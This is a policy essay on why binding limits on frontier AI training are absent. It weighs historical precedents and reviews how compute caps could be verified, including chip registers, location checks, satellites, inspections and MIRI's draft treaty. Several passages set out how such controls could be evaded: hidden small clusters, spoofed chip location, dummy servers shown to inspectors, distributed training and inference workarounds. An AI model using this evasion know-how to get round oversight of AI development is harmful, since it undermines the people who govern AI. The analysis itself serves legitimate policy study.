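Historians of technology disagree about how rare restraint is. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that it is more common than we think, because people forget the weapons that governments didn't build. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many still need analysis.

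Some of those candidates look doubtful. *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. A list of technologies that people held back from also has the opposite bias to the one Maas describes. AI Impacts has a similar list, which includes many cases it has not investigated. Such lists show that restraint is possible but can't show what causes it, because the same factors may have been present when people went ahead.

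Vaynman and Volpe handled this better by studying every weapon technology that met their criteria, whether or not anyone had managed to limit it. They left out technologies that merely support weapons, such as communications, because nobody had tried very hard to limit them, and counting them as failures would have made the theory look stronger than it was. But that exclusion probably rules out much of AI as well. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) instead pairs each international agreement it reviews with a case of non-compliance, so that an agreement isn't judged a success just because it is still in force.

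Published accounts can make a restraint look firmer than it is. *Artificial Intelligence for CRISPR Guide RNA Design* (2025) reports that about 70 of 96 countries had "explicit bans or moratoria" on germline editing and that the WHO's experts recommended a continuing moratorium. But the survey behind that figure included guidelines without penalties, and the experts did not recommend a moratorium.

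A more basic limit of nuclear history is that it happened only once, and nobody can rerun it without the treaties to see what difference they made. Hatz takes this point from several of the works in the review but still defends the comparison with AI, partly because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

There are only eight earlier cases, several of them about the same kind of research, so the evidence is strongest where larger surveys agree with it. They agree that it matters how much the restrained party valued what it gave up and whether it could observe its rivals. There is decent evidence that a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden also helps. The effects of having a single funder or few laboratories are very hard to separate from the effect of low commercial value, because both mostly appear alongside it. AI has fairly few leading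 developers, which may make a limit easier to maintain, but this is one of the factors with the weakest evidence.

This is also a reason to be careful with popular precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept research prohibitions. Asilomar is much weaker evidence that companies would accept an indefinite ban on their main product, because the scientists who accepted those prohibitions expected to resume the work soon and little money was yet at stake.

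### Whether AI is a different kind of thing

A limit on training the largest models would cover a much narrower activity than AI in general, which weakens some people's objection that none of these comparisons apply because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Scharre and Lamberth write that a military pledge of "no AI" would resemble a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, but they also note that governments did limit particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. A limit on training the largest models would be closer to the limits on those products.

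*The Tragedy of Productivity* tries to quantify the difference by grading each problem from 1 (low) to 4 (extreme) on five conditions: how many actors there are, how much each harms the others by going ahead, how strong the incentive is to go ahead when others do, how much everyone loses, and how hard enforcement is. The score is 10 raised to the average grade. AI's grades are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.6 and give a score of about 3,981. Nuclear rivalry averages 3 and scores 1,000.

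The gap depends entirely on the three grades of "extreme". If all three were only "high", AI would also score 1,000. The author accepts that the two grades for stakes could be lower for today's systems, but keeps enforcement at "extreme" because developers can hide training runs. The author also concedes that large-scale computing is partly observable, so the enforcement grade is debatable too. AI may well be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, but these figures can't show that it is a different kind of problem.

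A better argument is that a limit on AI may be able to tolerate fewer failures than other limits. The ban on heritable editing is still mostly a success despite the serious violation of three edited children. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a limit that worked as well as the best ones in the table might not be good enough. This affects what a limit would have to achieve, but AI's commercial value and the rivalry around it are enough to explain why no limit exists.

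### Whether governments thought the risk too uncertain

Governments may have decided that the evidence didn't justify a halt. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the shared alarm after Hiroshima with the lack of any international consensus on AI risk. Deciding against a halt was defensible in 2023. Even Amodei, who now wants a slowdown, thinks a pause made little sense then.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the biologists of 1974 stopped over a danger they called potential rather than demonstrated, though they were giving up only a few months. People reasonably ask for more evidence when a precaution requires a larger sacrifice, so it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the sacrifice. Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown included both the uncertainty of the risk and the sacrifice involved. If evidence of danger keeps growing and governments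 still adopt no limit, uncertainty will explain less of their inaction.

### Whether the campaigns asked for the wrong thing

The 2023 pause letter was vaguer and more open-ended than the biologists' 1974 letter, and the sacrifice it called for would have fallen mostly on people who hadn't signed it. A better letter might have won more support from researchers who shared the signers' fears but criticised the plan.

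A narrower, more specific proposal probably wouldn't have produced a binding limit. California's SB 1047 was far more specific and left training largely alone, but the governor vetoed it. New York dropped its narrower ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Even the National Security Agency's reported request, which named two companies and one line of research, led to no announced pause.

Narrow requests sometimes succeed. The EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content, a clearly defined product that few respectable companies wanted to sell. Like the 1974 pause, that ban was precise and required little sacrifice, so campaigners can't learn from either case how much a precise request would achieve when it requires a lot.

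## Limiting and verifying AI computing power

Most detailed proposals for a binding limit on frontier AI would cap training compute, because governments can count it more easily than anything else a developer needs. Chips are physical objects, the largest models need tens of thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set in seconds. Inspectors could probably enforce a cap today on very large training runs in data centres they know about. They would struggle to find a hidden site with a few thousand chips, and better training methods make such sites more useful every year.

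### From chips to a training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the narrow supply chain for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments with access to these companies could track each new chip from the factory to its owner.

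As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold in California's law.

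Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, after an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run, an H100 might sustain 4 × 10^14. A data centre with 100,000 of them would then perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in about 35 days. With 10,000 chips the same run would take almost a year, and with 1,000 it would take more than nine years. Inspectors can't observe the operations directly, but if they can prevent anyone from secretly gathering many chips, they can make a forbidden run too slow to be worth trying.

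### What each method can check

| Method | Detects | Misses | Reveals to inspectors | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before it began | Who owns how many chips | About a year away |
| Location check | A working chip in the wrong country | Chips in transit or switched off | Rough location | Prototype |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | Small or disguised sites | A site's size and power use | In use |
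| On-site inspection | Missing or fake chips at a known site | Unknown sites | Layout and equipment | Ready, but needs many staff |
| Workload records | Forbidden training on declared chips | Undeclared chips | Code, data and customers' activity | Partly developed |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Projects with loyal or frightened staff | Whatever the person knows | Ready where the law protects them |
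| Embedded evaluators | Broken promises, new training methods | Organisations that don't admit them | Much of a company's research | Just starting |

A chip register would list each chip's serial number and owner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, could test such a register by recalling chips at random. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which would be difficult if the chip were really in another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so a few recalls would cause little disruption.

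Chips that companies have already sold are the harder problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as the training run above needs, though nobody suggests they are all in one place.

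To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply. Making it seem closer is harder, but might be possible with a hacked server or an unusually fast private cable. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, a small expense for a company of Nvidia's size.

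Congress may soon require something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to make exporters equip AI chips with a security mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets officials choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits that need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December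 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures for that package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips the cooling units resemble those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Electricity records have similar limits and require the power company's cooperation. The 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on that one open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap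 and Barten still can't rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

In-person inspection is the best-tested method, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but it is still open to fraud. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read the labels and also check that the equipment works. Video inspections cost less, but AI can now fake a live feed. Inspectors can also focus too much on declared sites, as they did under the INF Treaty and in Iraq in the 1980s, where they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

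Inspectors need records of the workload to learn what the chips are doing. The operator declares each job, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether they get the same result. They can also measure power use and network traffic. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does, so limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would hinder training but allow ordinary use. A company would have good reason to fear that inspections would expose its trade secrets, especially if a rival government took part. Tamper-resistant features on the chips could limit what inspectors see, but in November 2025 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, estimated that good versions were two to five years away.

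Informants can reveal projects that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small group. The draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and void any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation. But informants can take years to come forward. The Soviet biological weapons programme had been running for more than a decade when a senior scientist defected in 1989 and described its scale.

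Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit, can see a company's plans and methods as well as its machines. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data-centre staff could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. The argument is convincing for known laboratories, but embedded inspectors don't help to find any others.

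### The draft agreement of November 2025

The draft treaty is the fullest attempt to combine these methods. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium above a set amount of compute. The 2025 version sets the following limits, which MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) left unchanged.

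| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

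The ban starts at about a twentieth of the compute that outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could exempt uses such as medical research and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because that many chips, using faster low-precision arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Owners of small clusters would therefore find it impractical to break the main ban.

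Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities and list them in a register, which they would update every 90 days. They would monitor new chips from the factory onwards and halt production wherever they could not do so. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or help people train models outside monitored sites. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and could add other members to it.

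A member suspected of cheating could face sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and under the draft the target should not treat this as aggression. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after years of demonstrated success in AI safety research, which could take decades.

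### Objections to the draft

The smallest sites that satellites can reliably find are 625 times the size of the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues admit that the limit would be hard to enforce. They rely on each government to search its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews. This could work against a private company, but it provides much less assurance that the government isn't hiding chips itself.

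The problem gets worse as the cap gets lower. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two would allow up to 10^27. The next table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach each level if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Cap (FLOP) | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
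| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A cap of 10^27 would be fairly easy to verify but might allow a dangerous model. A cap of 10^24 leaves a much larger safety margin, but someone cheating with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it within a month. The draft's low cap makes sense if a violation just above it would be harmless and inspectors only need to catch much larger ones. It works less well if each government treats any breach as a reason to leave the agreement.

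Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed by consensus. Since the council would begin with only the United States and China, either could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services, but a right to inspect that the suspected country can veto is much weaker than the INF Treaty's right to surprise inspections.

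Threats of force are also more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power. Neither the United States nor China is likely to promise to accept an attack on its data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that countries would use force anyway once they understood the danger, and that saying so explicitly strengthens deterrence.

The research restrictions would probably attract the most domestic opposition. They would cover ordinary mathematics and programming, and a few people with common hardware could break them unnoticed. Critics also fear that a state that tracks researchers and chips would abuse its powers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap on computing power would soon fail without the restrictions, and that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power far more than the restrictions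 would. Their first argument is stronger because it follows from how quickly training methods improve, whereas the second is strong only for readers who already think superintelligence is near.

### How a cap erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The draft relies on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if a government caps compute at a tenth of the level it considers dangerous, developers could reach the same capability under the cap after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). That would take 1.4 years if the compute needed fell fivefold a year, and one year if it fell tenfold. The 2024 estimate describes a period before AI systems did much AI research, so the current rate may well be higher.

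Progress can also come in jumps. The same research credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Erosion also makes dangerous training possible at smaller sites, which are harder to find. The run in the first example needed 100,000 chips for 35 days. If the compute required fell threefold a year, 10,000 chips could match the result in the same time after about two years, and 1,000 chips after about four. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips, and faster chips would make such a site sufficient sooner.

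The draft allows its technical body to lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The members would hold a full review only every three years. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 over that time. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on the United States and China approving smaller changes between reviews.

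### Ways around a training cap

A cap on training does not limit the computing used to run a model. Reasoning models improve their answers by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so a developer can make a model more capable without a larger training run. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The 100,000 chips in the example could in theory produce 20 million tokens a second from a model with 10^12 parameters, enough for 200,000 copies that each write 100 tokens a second. Real systems produce fewer because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory, but a data centre that trains nothing could still run a very large automated research staff.

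Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. Now that AI systems help to build their successors, a new draft would probably need to limit some uses as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would scan prompts and outputs for forbidden research. This might work in monitored data centres, but it would mean checking everyone's conversations to catch a few people.

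Distributed training spreads one run over many sites. The chips have to exchange updates, which is slow over ordinary internet connections, but newer methods need less communication. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are. To match a single 10,000-chip data centre, a violator would need 625 clusters of 16 chips, which would be difficult to organise but also difficult to detect.

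Open-weight models also weaken a cap, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The draft therefore limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. At the speed the draft assumes, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach that limit in about 73 days. Each stronger open-weight model released before an agreement gives anyone who evades the agreement a better starting point.

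China's own chipmaking matters less for now because its output is small. But records from Nvidia and TSMC don't cover Huawei, and only Beijing can admit inspectors to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. The main difficulty is therefore getting China's consent. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, also poses a diplomatic problem because China does not accept it as a separate country. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

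### Export controls

The United States already limits China's computing power by blocking the sale of some chips. These controls deny supply, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does, and don't restrict what American companies train. They began in October 2022 and have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

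BIS tightened the controls on 16 November 2026, the week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The new rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the US. Officials fear that buyers in these five countries will pass the chips on. The US government had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, since 2024 as part of an inquiry into chips diverted to China (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)).

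The rule also covers remote access, which had allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more computing power than about 760 H100 chips to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The exact threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and precision on which an H100 scores 15,824. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

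At the speed used earlier, 760 chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations but 38 days to perform 10^24. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips at one site to exceed the draft agreement's cap, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. It could also rent from several data centres, since the rule adds their capacity together only if they are linked to work as one. The same rule removed most of what remained of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the parameters of some AI models.

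These controls could support a mutual limit. They keep the number of countries with large clusters small and give governments a reason to develop registers, location checks and auditing, which Avellar and Grunewald think could later serve an international agreement. They also let the United States offer China chips in return for accepting inspectors. Under the draft, members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial.

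But export controls can also make a limit harder to agree on. They encourage China to build a chip industry that outsiders can't monitor, and they create a market for smuggled chips, which a register would miss. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records that an inspector could read, whereas one that switches to Huawei chips at home may not. Beijing may also find it hard to see chip tracking as neutral after American officials have used it for years to enforce a ban on China. Access to American chips is also becoming a weaker incentive for China to accept a limit, as its reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 suggests.

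On balance, the controls probably help while Chinese production remains small, provided the United States is willing to trade them for a limit on both countries. If it keeps them whatever China does, they give China no reason to accept inspectors.

### Design choices and their costs

Governments could start a register of new chips before they agree on a cap. A register would have few drawbacks beyond requiring companies to disclose what they own, and every year of delay adds chips that someone will have to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if tracking new chips works, governments need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins.

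The evidence on detection favours a first cap nearer to 10^27 than 10^24, with random inspections of every large data centre. A limit is more likely to last if each side can check that the other is complying. However, a cap this high might permit a dangerous model, and anyone who thinks current models are already close to dangerous will reasonably find it too loose.

To keep up with better training methods, the cap could fall by two-thirds each year unless the parties agreed to leave it alone. If they did nothing, the limit would tighten, whereas under the draft it would weaken. Companies would find it harder to plan, and if research slowed, the cap would become stricter than necessary. The approach would also stop working eventually, because a cap that started at 10^27 would fall below 10^25 in a little over four years, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips could then break it in a month.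 Such a cap could give safety research a few years, but not the decades that Scher and colleagues think it may need, unless governments also restricted AI research or became much better at finding small sites.

The rules should probably cover the large-scale use of AI to do AI research, since a training cap alone now leaves out much of what people fear. Inspectors could check only the developers' own data centres, where they would have to read research logs but not the public's conversations. They could then miss a model running elsewhere.

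Each country could appoint its own evaluators to examine its companies' training methods, while the other country's inspectors count chips and measure power use. Companies would find this much easier to accept than a rival government's staff in their laboratories. But each government would have to trust the other's evaluators about anything its own inspectors couldn't learn from chip counts and power use.

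The United States could also begin with a law for its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. American inspectors would gain practice, and the government could offer China a working system to copy. But the United States would give up part of its lead, and how much would depend on how long China took to join.
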